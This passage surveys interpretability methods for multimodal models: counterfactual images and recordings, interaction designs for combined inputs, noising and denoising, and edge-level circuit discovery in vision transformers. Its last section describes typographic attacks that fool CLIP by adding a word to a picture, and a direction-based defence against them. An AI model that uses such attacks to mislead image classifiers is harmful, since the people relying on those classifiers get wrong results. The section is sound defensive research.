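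They also found that BLIP's heads had effects of up to 20% when they changed the picture and 6% when they changed the text, and took this as a sign that BLIP depends more on the picture. But the two changes have no common scale. For the text, they replaced both answer options with wrong ones from another question, and it isn't clear whether that is a larger or smaller change than replacing a puppy with a goat in the picture.

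### A random picture with another answer

Nikankin and colleagues skip the work of matching. For each prompt, they randomly pick another prompt from the same task with a different answer. The more the task's pictures vary, the more the two prompts differ in ways other than the answer.

Their arithmetic images each show a calculation in large black type, centred on a white 75 × 338 pixel background, so two images differ only in the digits and the operator. For questions about spatial order, they used computer-generated scenes of four coloured objects, in which the partner image also has different shapes and positions. For counting, they used an image generator to draw the objects and checked each picture by hand, because generators often produce the wrong number. This left at most 383 images, compared with 1,524 text prompts.

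The photographs of famous people vary most. Each athlete is paired with a random athlete from a different sport, so the face, clothes, pose and background all change at once. Nikankin and colleagues removed pictures with obvious clues, such as a basketball player holding a ball, because they wanted the model to recall a fact about the person. Less obvious clues are harder to remove. If most of the tennis players wear white, white clothing correlates with the answer, and averaging over pairs can't separate the two.

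Averaging over pairs can remove differences unrelated to the answer, but only if the researcher averages before taking the absolute value. Suppose a component responds to background brightness and shifts the logit difference by +0.5 on one pair and −0.5 on the next. Nikankin and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair and then average, so this component scores 0.5. Cho and colleagues average first, so it scores 0. With random partners, where incidental differences are large, taking the absolute value first is more likely to include irrelevant components in the circuit.

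### Editing part of a picture

Researchers can change part of the first photograph instead of finding a second one. Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can fill a marked region to match a written description, a technique called inpainting. For instance, they could take a picture of a man sitting on sand and put a chair under him. The rest of the picture stays nearly the same, and the edited version still has a definite, different answer.

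Patching BLIP with these edited images produced a pattern across layers very similar to the one from matched photographs. Since the edited images keep most of the original background, this suggests that differences between backgrounds did not produce the earlier pattern, at least at the level of whole layers. But the edits weren't always good. The generator sometimes added extra fingers to a hand, and it did better with a plain word such as "grass" than with "meadow".

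Żukowska and colleagues search for circuits in vision transformers by using inpainting to remove the object altogether. Their pictures come from ForAug, a dataset based on ImageNet photographs. A segmentation model outlines the main object, the pixels inside the outline are deleted, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. A picture of a zebra on grassland becomes one of grassland alone. They argue that this minimizes unnatural traces, so that any drop in performance reflects the missing object.

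This isolates the object better than matched photographs do, because both images have the same background. But it also hides any use the model makes of the background. If a classifier recognises zebras partly by the grassland around them, patching the components that carry that information changes nothing, because the grassland is in both images. Those components will be missing from the circuit even though they help with the task.

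Removing the zebra also leaves a picture of empty grassland, which doesn't have a definite answer of its own as a picture of a horse would. The comparison therefore finds components that respond to a zebra being there, and some of these might respond to any large animal. A shadow or reflection outside the zebra's outline may also remain after the edit. This kind of edit needs a specific region to change, but the time of day or the mood of a scene affects the whole picture.

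### Changing one word in a recording

For speech, the natural starting point is a pair of sentences that differ in one word. Cho and colleagues took their pairs from ALME, a benchmark that has a written original and a written counterfactual for each item but a human recording of only the original. They synthesised both recordings, because synthesising only the missing one would have left every pair with one human voice and one artificial voice.

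One of their pairs is "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and "Open stations are shown in normal font". The question is "What type of stations are shown in normal font?", and the model chooses between A and B, with "Open" and "Closed" assigned to the letters at random.

As text, this pair is close to ideal. If the tokeniser gives each of the two adjectives one token, the prompts have equal length and their input embeddings differ only at the first word. When an internal value at "font" differs between the two runs, the decoder must have carried the difference there from the start of the sentence. However, changing the adjective changes slightly more than the fact. "Open" can also be a verb, so the sentence could at first be an instruction. The counterfactual is also the more plausible claim, because a map would more naturally use its normal font for open stations, so a model could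 favour it without fully processing the sentence.

All of that also applies to speech, where the timing changes too. Suppose the model uses 25 audio tokens per second, and "Closed" lasts 0.48 seconds and "Open" 0.36 seconds. Even if the synthesiser pronounces every later word identically, those words begin three tokens earlier in the "Open" recording.

| Word | Tokens in the "Closed" recording | Tokens in the "Open" recording |
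|---|---:|---:|
| Closed / Open | 1–12 | 1–9 |
| stations | 13–27 | 10–24 |
| are | 28–31 | 25–28 |
| shown | 32–41 | 29–38 |

Patching position 25 would now replace the end of "stations" with the beginning of "are". The model might react strongly, but to the damaged sentence rather than to the difference between open and closed. AP-IG has the same problem, because the difference between the two lists of input embeddings is nonzero almost throughout for speech, while for text it is zero everywhere except at the first word.

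Adding three tokens of silence to the end of the shorter recording makes the total lengths equal but changes nothing in the table. Slowing the whole recording spreads the error out but leaves the middle misaligned. If the two versions have 72 and 69 tokens, stretching the shorter one by about 4% makes the endings coincide, but "stations" still starts about 2.6 tokens early. A researcher could stretch only "Open" until it is as long as "Closed", but it would then be a third longer than the synthesiser made it and might sound odd.

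Cho and colleagues combine several of these measures. They had a language model rewrite sentences to the required length without changing the meaning or the answer, slightly adjusted speaking rate and padding, and discarded any pair whose recordings still had different numbers of audio tokens. For Qwen2-Audio, this left between 248 and 330 spoken pairs for each of four kinds of change (adjectives, negation, numbers and lengths of time). Equal token counts make patching possible, but they don't guarantee that a given position holds the same sound in both recordings.

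Changing a word can alter the sound of later words as well as their timing. People, and synthesisers trained on their speech, blend neighbouring sounds, so the first sound of "stations" may differ slightly after "closed" and after "open". A synthesiser that plans the melody of a whole sentence may also change the pitch of later words. The speech encoder then mixes information across time, so a difference in the changed word can reach the vectors for later words before the decoder runs. A changed value at a later word, which in text is evidence of work by the decoder, may in speech come from the recording or the encoder instead.

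Cho and colleagues patch only in English, to keep the structure of each pair the same, although they test other interventions in eight languages. Patching may be harder in other languages, partly because a single change of meaning can require several changes of form. In Arabic, "two times" is normally one word with a special ending for pairs, while "three times" is two words. Replacing "two" with "three" would therefore change the length of an Arabic sentence even in writing, while the rest of the English sentence would stay the same.

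### Voices, moods and other sounds

A recording also contains information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's identity, emotion and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech). Cho and colleagues did not study these, which are much harder to swap than words. A changed word has a definite start and end, but anger typically affects pitch, loudness, speed and voice quality throughout the sentence. An angry recording therefore differs from a calm one at every token, leaving no unchanged stretch for comparison.

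These properties also depend on each other. "You're leaving" becomes a question when the pitch rises at the end, but a person who asks it will probably also lengthen the last word. A researcher can make a cleaner comparison by raising the pitch and keeping the length fixed, but the voice may sound unnatural. An actor who records both versions will sound natural, but timing and loudness will change along with pitch. Researchers face the same choice when they change the speaker's identity. Voice conversion software can preserve the timing, but the new voice then keeps the old speaker's rhythm and may carry traces of the conversion.

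Sounds other than speech are easier in one respect, because they often have no words to align. For example, Cirillo and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify sounds from spectrograms, which are images that show how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. They stored the model's activations for the sound of a vacuum cleaner and inserted them, one MLP block at a time, into a run on the sound of rain. Patching the first block raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Patching only the second or only the third block also changed the prediction.

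The sounds of rain and a vacuum cleaner differ in many ways, so comparing them is like comparing an image with a random picture that has a different answer. The experiment also replaces a block's entire output. The result shows that the early blocks carry enough information to identify the vacuum cleaner, but not whether that information is about the motor's hum, the steadiness of the sound or its loudness. Separating these would require a third recording, such as the same vacuum cleaner with the hum filtered out.

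White noise is also used in audio work. Cirillo and colleagues describe a study in which researchers injected it into the internal values of speech recognisers' encoders to see how much the models rely on the sound itself versus the context of the sentence. In 85% of error cases, the noise restored accuracy on the sound, so something in the encoder's values had been contributing to the errors. But noise disturbs everything in the values it is added to, so the improvement alone doesn't identify what it was.

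### When the corruption causes the effect

All these techniques can produce activations that ordinary images or recordings never do, and later components may respond to that abnormality. In a noisy run, a patch can then restore the answer just by returning activations to a normal range, without carrying the fact under study. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda, which found that noise on token embeddings can produce such illusory results in language models. The opposite error, missing a component that does contribute, is also possible. In BLIP, lasting damage to the image could have hidden the contribution of the earlier layers.

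A comparison image or recording can contain editing artifacts even when it looks or sounds normal to a person. An inpainted patch of grass may be slightly smoother than the real grass around it, and a stretched word may have faint distortions. A model can pick up these artifacts, and faithfulness scores are unlikely to reveal that it has, because researchers usually test a circuit with the same kind of comparison input they used to find it. A component that responds to smooth patches will then seem useful both when they find the circuit and when they test it.

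One check is to build the comparison in two ways and see whether the same components stand out, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did with photographs and edited images. Another is to apply the same kind of corruption without changing the right answer. A researcher could inpaint a piece of empty grass next to the zebra, or synthesise "Closed stations are shown in normal font" twice at slightly different speeds. A component with a large effect is then responding to the editing or the timing. If a head scores 0.8 when "Closed" becomes "Open" and 0.7 when the original sentence runs slightly slower, most of its score probably comes from the timing.

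## Ablating a circuit when two inputs carry the evidence

So far, each comparison has changed one input, such as the picture or the recording, and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. This works when only that input bears on the answer, but the surrounding text often does too. If a user sends a photograph of a red bus with the caption "Our new red bus" and asks what colour the bus is, the picture and caption are redundant evidence, because either is enough. If the photograph shows a number 12 bus, the text says that the 12 goes to the harbour, and the user asks where this bus is going, the evidence is complementary, because answering requires both. If the photograph shows a red bus and the caption says "blue", the evidence conflicts.

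These terms describe the inputs, not how the model uses them. Given a picture of a red bus and a caption that says the bus is red, a model may rely on the caption and ignore the picture. We can't determine whether it does this by ablating one input.

### Four runs instead of two

A two-by-two design runs the model with both inputs intact, with only the image corrupted, with only the text corrupted, and with both corrupted. For the bus, a researcher could turn the photograph grey and shorten the caption to "Our new bus", so that neither favours "red" over "blue". Let $m(i,t)$ be the logit difference, where $i$ and $t$ are 1 if the image or text is intact and 0 if it is corrupted. The interaction term is

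$$I = \big[m(1,1) - m(0,1)\big] - \big[m(1,0) - m(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the drop in logit difference from corrupting the image while the text is intact. The second is the drop when the text is already corrupted. If the model adds up the two pieces of evidence, the drops are equal and $I$ is zero. The table gives hypothetical logit differences for four ways a model might use the evidence.

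| Use of the evidence | Both intact | Image corrupted | Text corrupted | Both corrupted | $I$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Redundant | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Complementary | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Additive | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant case, corrupting either input lowers the logit difference by 1, while corrupting both lowers it by 4. A researcher who corrupts only the image would conclude that the model barely uses it and might drop the image pathway from the circuit, although the image alone supports a logit difference of 3. In the complementary case, corrupting either input lowers the logit difference by the full 4, so a researcher who corrupts only one would credit that input with the whole answer. The result shows that the input is necessary, but the researcher would wrongly infer that it is also sufficient.

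Giving each input a single average score doesn't solve this. The Shapley value, a common way to share credit, averages an input's effect with and without the other input. The image's score is then (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in the redundant case, (4 + 0)/2 = 2 in the complementary case, and 2 in the additive case.

The interaction term also depends on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point. In the additive row, the logit differences are 4, 2, 2 and 0, so the interaction is 0. If "red" and "blue" are the only options, the corresponding probabilities of "red" are 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, and the interaction is about −0.28. This looks like redundancy, but only because probabilities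 level off near 1.

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the design within a single picture, to models that receive visual tokens at the input and again in deeper layers. The four runs pair a clean or degraded version of the picture at the input with a clean or degraded version in the deeper layers. The paper defines its interaction with the opposite sign, so a positive value means that clean later tokens help more when the earlier ones are degraded than when they are clean. If they help equally in both cases, the interaction is zero.

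### Removing evidence or reversing it

Circuit studies usually prefer a comparison input that calls for a different answer, such as a photograph of a blue bus. In a two-by-two design, this changes what the runs measure, because a blue bus captioned "Our new red bus" provides visual evidence that conflicts with the text rather than no visual evidence.

Suppose the model in the redundant row gives both inputs equal weight. With one input changed to blue, its logit difference is 0, and with both changed it is −4. The interaction is (4 − 0) − (0 − (−4)) = 0, so it doesn't detect the redundancy. The same happens whenever each input names an answer and the model treats the two answers alike. Changing both inputs then flips the sign of the original logit difference, and the two runs with only one input changed have opposite logit differences, so the interaction is zero. Conflicting inputs can show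 which source the model follows, but detecting redundancy requires an input that favours neither answer.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, therefore used three states for each input. They gave four open vision-language models simple drawn scenes and short notes about where one object was relative to another. The picture and the note could each support the relation in the question, support its opposite or support neither, which makes nine combinations. In 1,510 cases, the picture and the note agreed and the model answered correctly. In 682 of these, the model was at least as sure of its answer with no image or with a blank grey one, so removing the image did not reveal its influence. When Liu and colleagues reversed the relation in the picture, the model's preference moved towards the reversed relation in 91% of the 682 cases, and its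 answer changed in 32%.

Two of the four models supplied 636 of those cases, so the pattern may be less common in other models. The experiment also measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show which components responded to the picture. But it gives a good reason not to remove an image pathway from a circuit just because the answer stays the same without the image.

Sources can also conflict within text, where patching is easier. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between program code and the comments or names that describe it. For each of 45 short programs, the researchers wrote a consistent version, one with a misleading description and one with altered code. When code and description disagreed, four language models' accuracy in predicting the program's output fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and many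 of their errors matched the description. These versions fill three of the four cells, leaving out the one where code and description both change and agree on the new behaviour.

### Noising and denoising

Patching can also work in either direction. Noising inserts corrupted values into an intact run to see what breaks the answer, as in the indirect-object example. Denoising inserts intact values into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer, as in the noise experiments on BLIP. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other.

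If we replace the whole image in the two-by-two example, noising in the redundant case lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, while denoising raises it from 0 to 3. In the complementary case, noising lowers it by 4 and denoising doesn't change it, since the text is still corrupted. The interaction term is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, which is 1 − 3 = −2 in the redundant case and 4 − 0 = 4 in the complementary case. A study that patches in one direction therefore measures only one of the two brackets in the formula.

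Suppose head A brings evidence from the image, head B brings evidence from the text, and block C combines them and produces the answer. If either source is enough, C acts like a logical OR. Denoising A then restores the answer, but noising A has little effect because B still supplies enough evidence. If both sources are necessary, C acts like a logical AND, so noising A breaks the answer and denoising A alone doesn't restore it. In both cases, noising and denoising each reveal C.

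That makes C easy to overrate. C's stored value from the intact input already contains the result of A and B's work, so restoring it can bring back the whole answer without revealing where the evidence came from. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented text circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Denoising could likewise miss the inputs to a late component that combines a picture with a question.

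Redundancy also affects which circuit a search returns. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a circuit needs only one branch of an OR to be faithful, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit will discard the other. With ACDC, the order in which the algorithm visits the edges determines which branch survives. For the red bus, one order could produce a circuit that relies on the picture and another could produce one that relies on the caption, both with good faithfulness scores. Attribution patching in the noising direction may find neither branch, because each appears to have little effect while the other is intact.

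Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to an AND, those found only by denoising belong to an OR, and those found by both make additive contributions. They tested this classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two additive edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

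Searching both ways adds little computation, but the two searches have to keep about the same number of edges. Otherwise, an additive edge that falls just below the smaller circuit's cutoff will look like part of an AND or an OR. The combined circuits were no more faithful than ordinary ones of the same size, but removing them from the model did more damage than removing circuits found by noising alone. The researchers tested only text tasks, so it is still unclear how well the method separates image and text pathways.

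### A third input

Each extra input doubles the number of runs, from four with two inputs to eight with three. If each input can also support the opposite answer, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, three inputs give 27 combinations. Going from two inputs to three also raises the number of interactions to estimate from one to four: one for each pair and one for all three together.

Testing inputs only in pairs can miss redundancy. In a video, for example, the speaker's lips, voice and caption might all give the same word, with any one of them enough for the model to predict it. If a researcher corrupts the lips, the voice or both but leaves the caption intact, the logit difference might stay at 4, the same as in the uncorrupted run. Neither the lips nor the voice would appear to matter, and their interaction would be zero.

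Researchers can check for interactions in fewer runs by corrupting each input alone and then all of them together. With three inputs, this takes five runs instead of eight, counting the intact one. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the inputs interact, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* makes this comparison for three later entry points for visual tokens. Researchers can likewise ablate a text circuit and an audio circuit together. Testing every combination of individual components soon becomes impractical. A decoder with 272 attention heads, like Gemma-3-4B's, has 36,856 pairs of heads, before counting positions, neurons or larger groups.

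Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, studied three inputs by controlling where the evidence was, instead of ablating components. They gave four open models simple logic puzzles. From the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", for example, the model should conclude that Bob is purple. The rules were always written, but a fact could appear as text, synthesised speech or a small diagram. Each condition had 1,000 puzzles with four answer options. The researchers sorted the puzzles into six patterns:

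| Pattern | What the inputs hold | Accuracy with all three inputs (%) | Accuracy with the facts in text only (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Equivalence | The same sufficient fact three times | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| Alternative | Three different facts, each sufficient | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| Entailment | Successive steps of one chain, the last in text | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Independence | One useful fact, with distractors elsewhere | 70.3 | 94.5 |
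| Complementary | Three facts, all necessary | 52.0 | 94.6 |
| Contradictory | Three facts that imply different answers | – | – |

The equivalence and alternative patterns both contain redundant evidence, but they gave different results. In the equivalence pattern, adding a spoken and a drawn copy of a written fact lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points. In the alternative pattern, adding two different facts, each sufficient for the answer, raised it by 1.7. A redundant input can therefore lower accuracy, and ablating it may improve the answer. In the contradictory pattern, Baichuan-Omni gave the diagram's answer most often (49%), Qwen2.5-Omni gave the speech's (45%), and the other two models gave the text's. Qwen's result is surprising because, in the independence puzzles, it did slightly better when all the facts were written than when they were all spoken.

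The complementary result is the hardest to use for circuit discovery. Baichuan answered only 30% of these puzzles correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there may be no working circuit to find. The comparison also moves facts between inputs instead of removing them. It shows that spreading the facts out makes the puzzle harder, but not how much each fact contributes, so it can't be used to calculate an interaction term.

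In one intervention inside Qwen2.5-Omni's decoder, Wang, Hou and colleagues made attention in the first four layers more even across positions, and accuracy on the independence puzzles rose. The same change in middle or late layers had little effect. The model may therefore start to give some inputs too much weight in the early layers, but the intervention covers whole layers, so it doesn't identify particular heads.

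### Choosing a replacement for an image token

Mean ablation is harder to interpret for images than for text. In the indirect-object templates, an average at a given position mixes one name with other names, whereas an average at an image position mixes whatever appears there, perhaps a dog's ear, a patch of grass and part of a wall. The result isn't the value for a neutral picture, and may not be the value for any picture. Conmy and colleagues cite earlier objections that zero and mean ablation can both take the model too far from activations it could produce.

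An average can also preserve the evidence it is supposed to remove. In the earlier example, the dog fills 16 of the 256 image tokens, in a different place in each picture. If a feature for dogs has the value 8 at those tokens and 0 elsewhere, its total is 128. If the dogs are spread evenly over the grid, the average at each position is 0.5, so the ablated image has a weak dog signal at all 256 positions and the total is still 128. A head that attends to one spot would lose most of the signal, but a head that averages over the whole image would receive the same value as before.

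Blank images can also hide what a picture contributes. In 682 cases studied by Liu and colleagues, the picture seemed to add nothing when compared with a blank image or no image. They also compared it with a picture of the same objects on the same background, lined up so that neither relation held. The original supported the answer more than this second picture did in 98% of the cases. An edited picture that keeps the objects and removes only the relevant fact is usually the easiest replacement to interpret, although it takes more work to make.

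Researchers can limit the ablation to certain positions, but removing the tokens over an object doesn't necessarily remove the information about it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the test pictures contain coloured squares, and the model has to use their left-to-right order. Swapping the squares' tokens and the strips of background around them switched the model's answer to the other colour. The paper concludes that the encoder also spreads information about order over background tokens. Ablating only the squares' tokens could therefore leave a usable copy of that information in the background, making the evidence redundant even within a single picture.

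A drop in performance is easier to interpret than no drop. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that accuracy on node colour, node shape and edge colour fell when values were replaced with the dataset-wide mean at positions where a simple classifier could read off a diagram's properties. This happened in all four models, in both the vision encoder and the language model. The replaced values evidently mattered to the answers. If accuracy had not dropped, those positions might still have held the information, with the model relying on a copy elsewhere.

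The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. In the study of code and comments, Abdelsalam and colleagues found that the effect of patching peaked around layer 2 for the changed words, around layers 10 and 11 for a few tokens between those words and the final position, and between layers 23 and 26 for the final position. If image evidence moves through a decoder in a similar way, ablating the image positions in a late layer could come after the evidence has reached the question or the answer position.

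### Language and vision in robot control

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two such models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Both have a vision-language model that processes the scene and the instruction, and an action module that turns the result into movements. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the roughly 101,000 time steps in LIBERO-10, a set of recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks in simulation.

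The experiment used five corruptions of the instruction: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction. The camera images stayed intact, so the experiment covers two of the four cells, the one with both inputs intact and the one with only the text corrupted.

Since the output is a movement, there are no two words whose logits researchers could compare. The action module instead starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of movements. For scoring, the researchers mix noise $x_0$ with the demonstrated movements $x_1$ and ask the module for the change that leads from one to the other. The error is

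$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| v - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the module's prediction. Suppose the noise is 1 and the demonstrated value is 5, so the right change is 4. With a corrupted instruction the module predicts 3, for an error of 1. If restoring one layer's original value moves the prediction to 3.5, the error falls to 0.25, and the patch has an effect of −0.75.

Error is always measured against the original demonstration, even when the instruction has been changed from "left" to "right". A robot that correctly follows the new instruction therefore gets a high error, and so does one that follows neither instruction. For this reason, Wulff and Cangelosi claim to show where language influences the movement, not whether the models understand the language. The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret, because the formulas describe denoising but a later passage describes inserting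 corrupted values, which would reverse the signs.

Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in magnitude in the early layers, especially layer 1 of π0.5's action module and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T's. Naming an absent object had a much smaller estimated effect, which in GR00T was almost the same as that of using a synonym. These estimates come from attribution patching, which the researchers checked against real patching in selected layers. The correlation between the two was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. The π0.5 estimates are therefore a poor guide to which layers matter, and for reversed directions they had the wrong sign in several layers.

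The small effect of changing object names in GR00T's instructions could mean that the model makes little use of them, or that the scene already provides the same information. The LIBERO scenes are simple and the instructions follow templates, so the layout may reveal which object the robot should pick up. Wulff and Cangelosi raise this possibility and say that the benchmark probably understates how sensitive the models are to language. They also cite work by Grant and colleagues, who found that visual activations alone could restore nearly the same behaviour when the instruction was empty. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the two missing runs, in which the scene no longer reveals the task.

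Those runs would need a different score, because squared error creates interactions of its own. If corrupting the image moves the prediction off target by 1, corrupting the text moves it by 1 in the same direction, and the two shifts add, then the squared error is 0 with neither input corrupted, 1 with either one corrupted, and 4 with both. The joint error is twice the sum of the separate errors, as in the redundant case, even though the two corruptions don't interact in their effect on the prediction.

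## Finding circuits inside a vision encoder

A vision encoder's only input is a picture, so it avoids the problem of competing evidence. Circuit research also began with this kind of network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. *Curve Detectors* describes an example in the image classifier InceptionV1, where ten neurons in one layer each respond to curves of a particular orientation, regardless of the curves' brightness, texture or colour. *Curve Circuits* (2021) works out the neurons' algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilds it by hand. The handmade neurons respond to test curves much as the learned ones do.

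Later methods automated the search but mostly returned sets of neurons or channels. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture. For instance, in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram and colleagues used the functional connections between layers to extract circuits for particular concepts. Żukowska and colleagues object that such circuits show which information a network encodes but not how that information moves through the network. This objection applies less to the work on curves, which followed weights from layer to layer. But that approach is harder to apply to a transformer, because the residual stream lets a head in layer 2 contribute directly to layer 11.

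Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) attributed the slow progress on vision models partly to a lack of software, and released a toolkit called *Prisma* to fill the gap. Prisma gives researchers one interface for storing and changing the internal values of more than 75 image and video transformers. It also includes over 80 ready-made sparse autoencoders, practice models with one to four layers, and an integration with the ACDC search algorithm.

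Early results suggest that maps built from features will be crowded. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, a sparse autoencoder needed more than 500 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 small. At about 50 positions per picture, that is roughly 25,000 active features per picture in a single layer. Parts of such a map can still be readable. In three vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces circuits that combine detectors for lines at different angles into curve detectors.

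### Searching edge by edge

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), uses whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and searches for edges. They describe it as the first method to bring circuit discovery on computation graphs to vision transformers. Prisma already had a link to ACDC, so the basic algorithm was available before Vi-CD. Vi-CD adds a smaller graph, comparison pictures with the object inpainted away, and tests on two widely used models.

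One of these models is ViT-B, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The other is the image encoder of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. OpenCLIP turns the picture and each class name into vectors and uses their dot product as the logit for that class, so its list of classes isn't fixed.

Both models have 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges because each head has three connections from every earlier component, one for each way it uses the residual stream. Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer one shared input node, so an earlier component's contribution reaches either all 12 heads or none. This cuts the number of edges into attention by at least a factor of 12. By the same counting, the graph has 2,041 edges: 870 into attention blocks, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 straight to the output.

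The smaller graph leaves out detail. In the indirect-object circuit, four specific heads influence three specific name movers. On that circuit, Vi-CD could show that the four heads send something to a later attention block, but not which heads in that block use it. Each edge also covers all positions in the picture, so the circuit doesn't show where the evidence was.

To test a candidate circuit, Żukowska and colleagues run the model on the original picture $x$ and the inpainted one $\tilde{x}$. If $r_u$ is the output of component $u$, a later component $v$ receives

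$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three components output 2, 5 and 1 on a picture of a zebra, and 0, 1 and 1 on the same picture without the zebra. In the full model, $v$ receives 8. If the circuit leaves out the second edge, $v$ receives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

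Vi-CD follows ACDC's edge-by-edge procedure, using 128 pictures of one class, all of which the model recognises. ACDC scores each removal by the change in the whole output distribution, but Vi-CD uses the "target logit difference". This appears to be the change in the logit of the class under study, since a picture of empty grassland has no competing class whose logit could be subtracted. Vi-CD's developers set the threshold for removing an edge separately for each class so that the circuit would keep more than 80% of the model's performance.

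They then judge the finished circuit by a different measure, its accuracy on pictures of the class. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. EAP-IG's circuits needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP.

However, accuracy on one class is a weak test, because a circuit that raised the score for "zebra" on every picture would get 100% on zebras without recognising them. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the result on pictures of both. They report that the merged circuits could classify the pictures without further training, which would be difficult if each circuit merely raised the score for its own class.

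### Why gradient estimates may fail here

EAP-IG performed poorly on images, even though it was the best method on average in the text benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Żukowska and colleagues don't explain why, but their results make some explanations more likely than others.

Part of the trouble may be the size of the change. Swapping a name alters one embedding, while removing a zebra alters every patch the animal covered, and a slope predicts large changes less reliably than small ones. Plain EAP should be the least accurate because it uses a single slope. EAP-IG also takes slopes at blends of the two inputs, but a blend of a zebra and empty grass is a partly transparent zebra. If the model recognises the animal only once it is about 45% opaque, the logit may barely change except for a jump within a narrow band, which a few blends could miss. More blends should then help a great deal,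 but going from 3 to 10 made only a marginal difference, so missing the jump is unlikely to be the main reason.

A more promising explanation is that gradient methods score each edge with all the others in place, so they can miss both of two redundant routes, as with the red bus and its caption. If two heads carry the same information about stripes, Vi-CD removes one head's edge, then tests the other's with the first gone. This time the logit falls, so Vi-CD keeps the second edge. If this explanation is right, much of Vi-CD's advantage comes from measuring again after each removal rather than from exact patching. Researchers could check by recomputing EAP-IG's scores after every small batch of removals.

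Vi-CD's repeated measurements take a lot of computation. It has to patch each edge at least once, so a complete search takes about 2,000 patched runs per class, each on a batch of 128 pictures, while EAP-IG needs only a handful of forward and backward passes. Gemma 3's encoder, with 27 layers of 16 heads, would have about 12,900 edges even with shared attention inputs, and it processes 4,096 patches, compared with 50 positions in OpenCLIP's encoder. It also produces vectors for a language model instead of class scores, so a researcher would have to run the language model too, or attach a classifier, to measure the effect of removing an edge.

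### Misleading words in a picture

CLIP can read text in images, which makes it easy to fool. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a picture, such as "orange" to a photograph of a dog, and the model names the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit behind this behaviour in OpenCLIP. They used the picture with the word as the original and the same picture without it as the comparison, so the search kept the edges that carry the word's influence.

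They then weakened that influence without removing the edges altogether. For each sending component, they averaged the difference between its outputs with and without the word, after scaling the outputs to the same length. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the added text. When the model processes a new picture, they change the component's output $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha \max(c, 0)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

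where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), full strength gives (0, 4) and half strength gives (1.5, 4). If $h$ points away from $v$, nothing changes. Since the direction belongs to the sending component, the experiment tests which components send the word more directly than it tests where they send it.

| Added text | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Accuracy on attacked pictures (%) |
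|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 |
| Words along the border (bezel) | 39.5 → 3.1 | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 |

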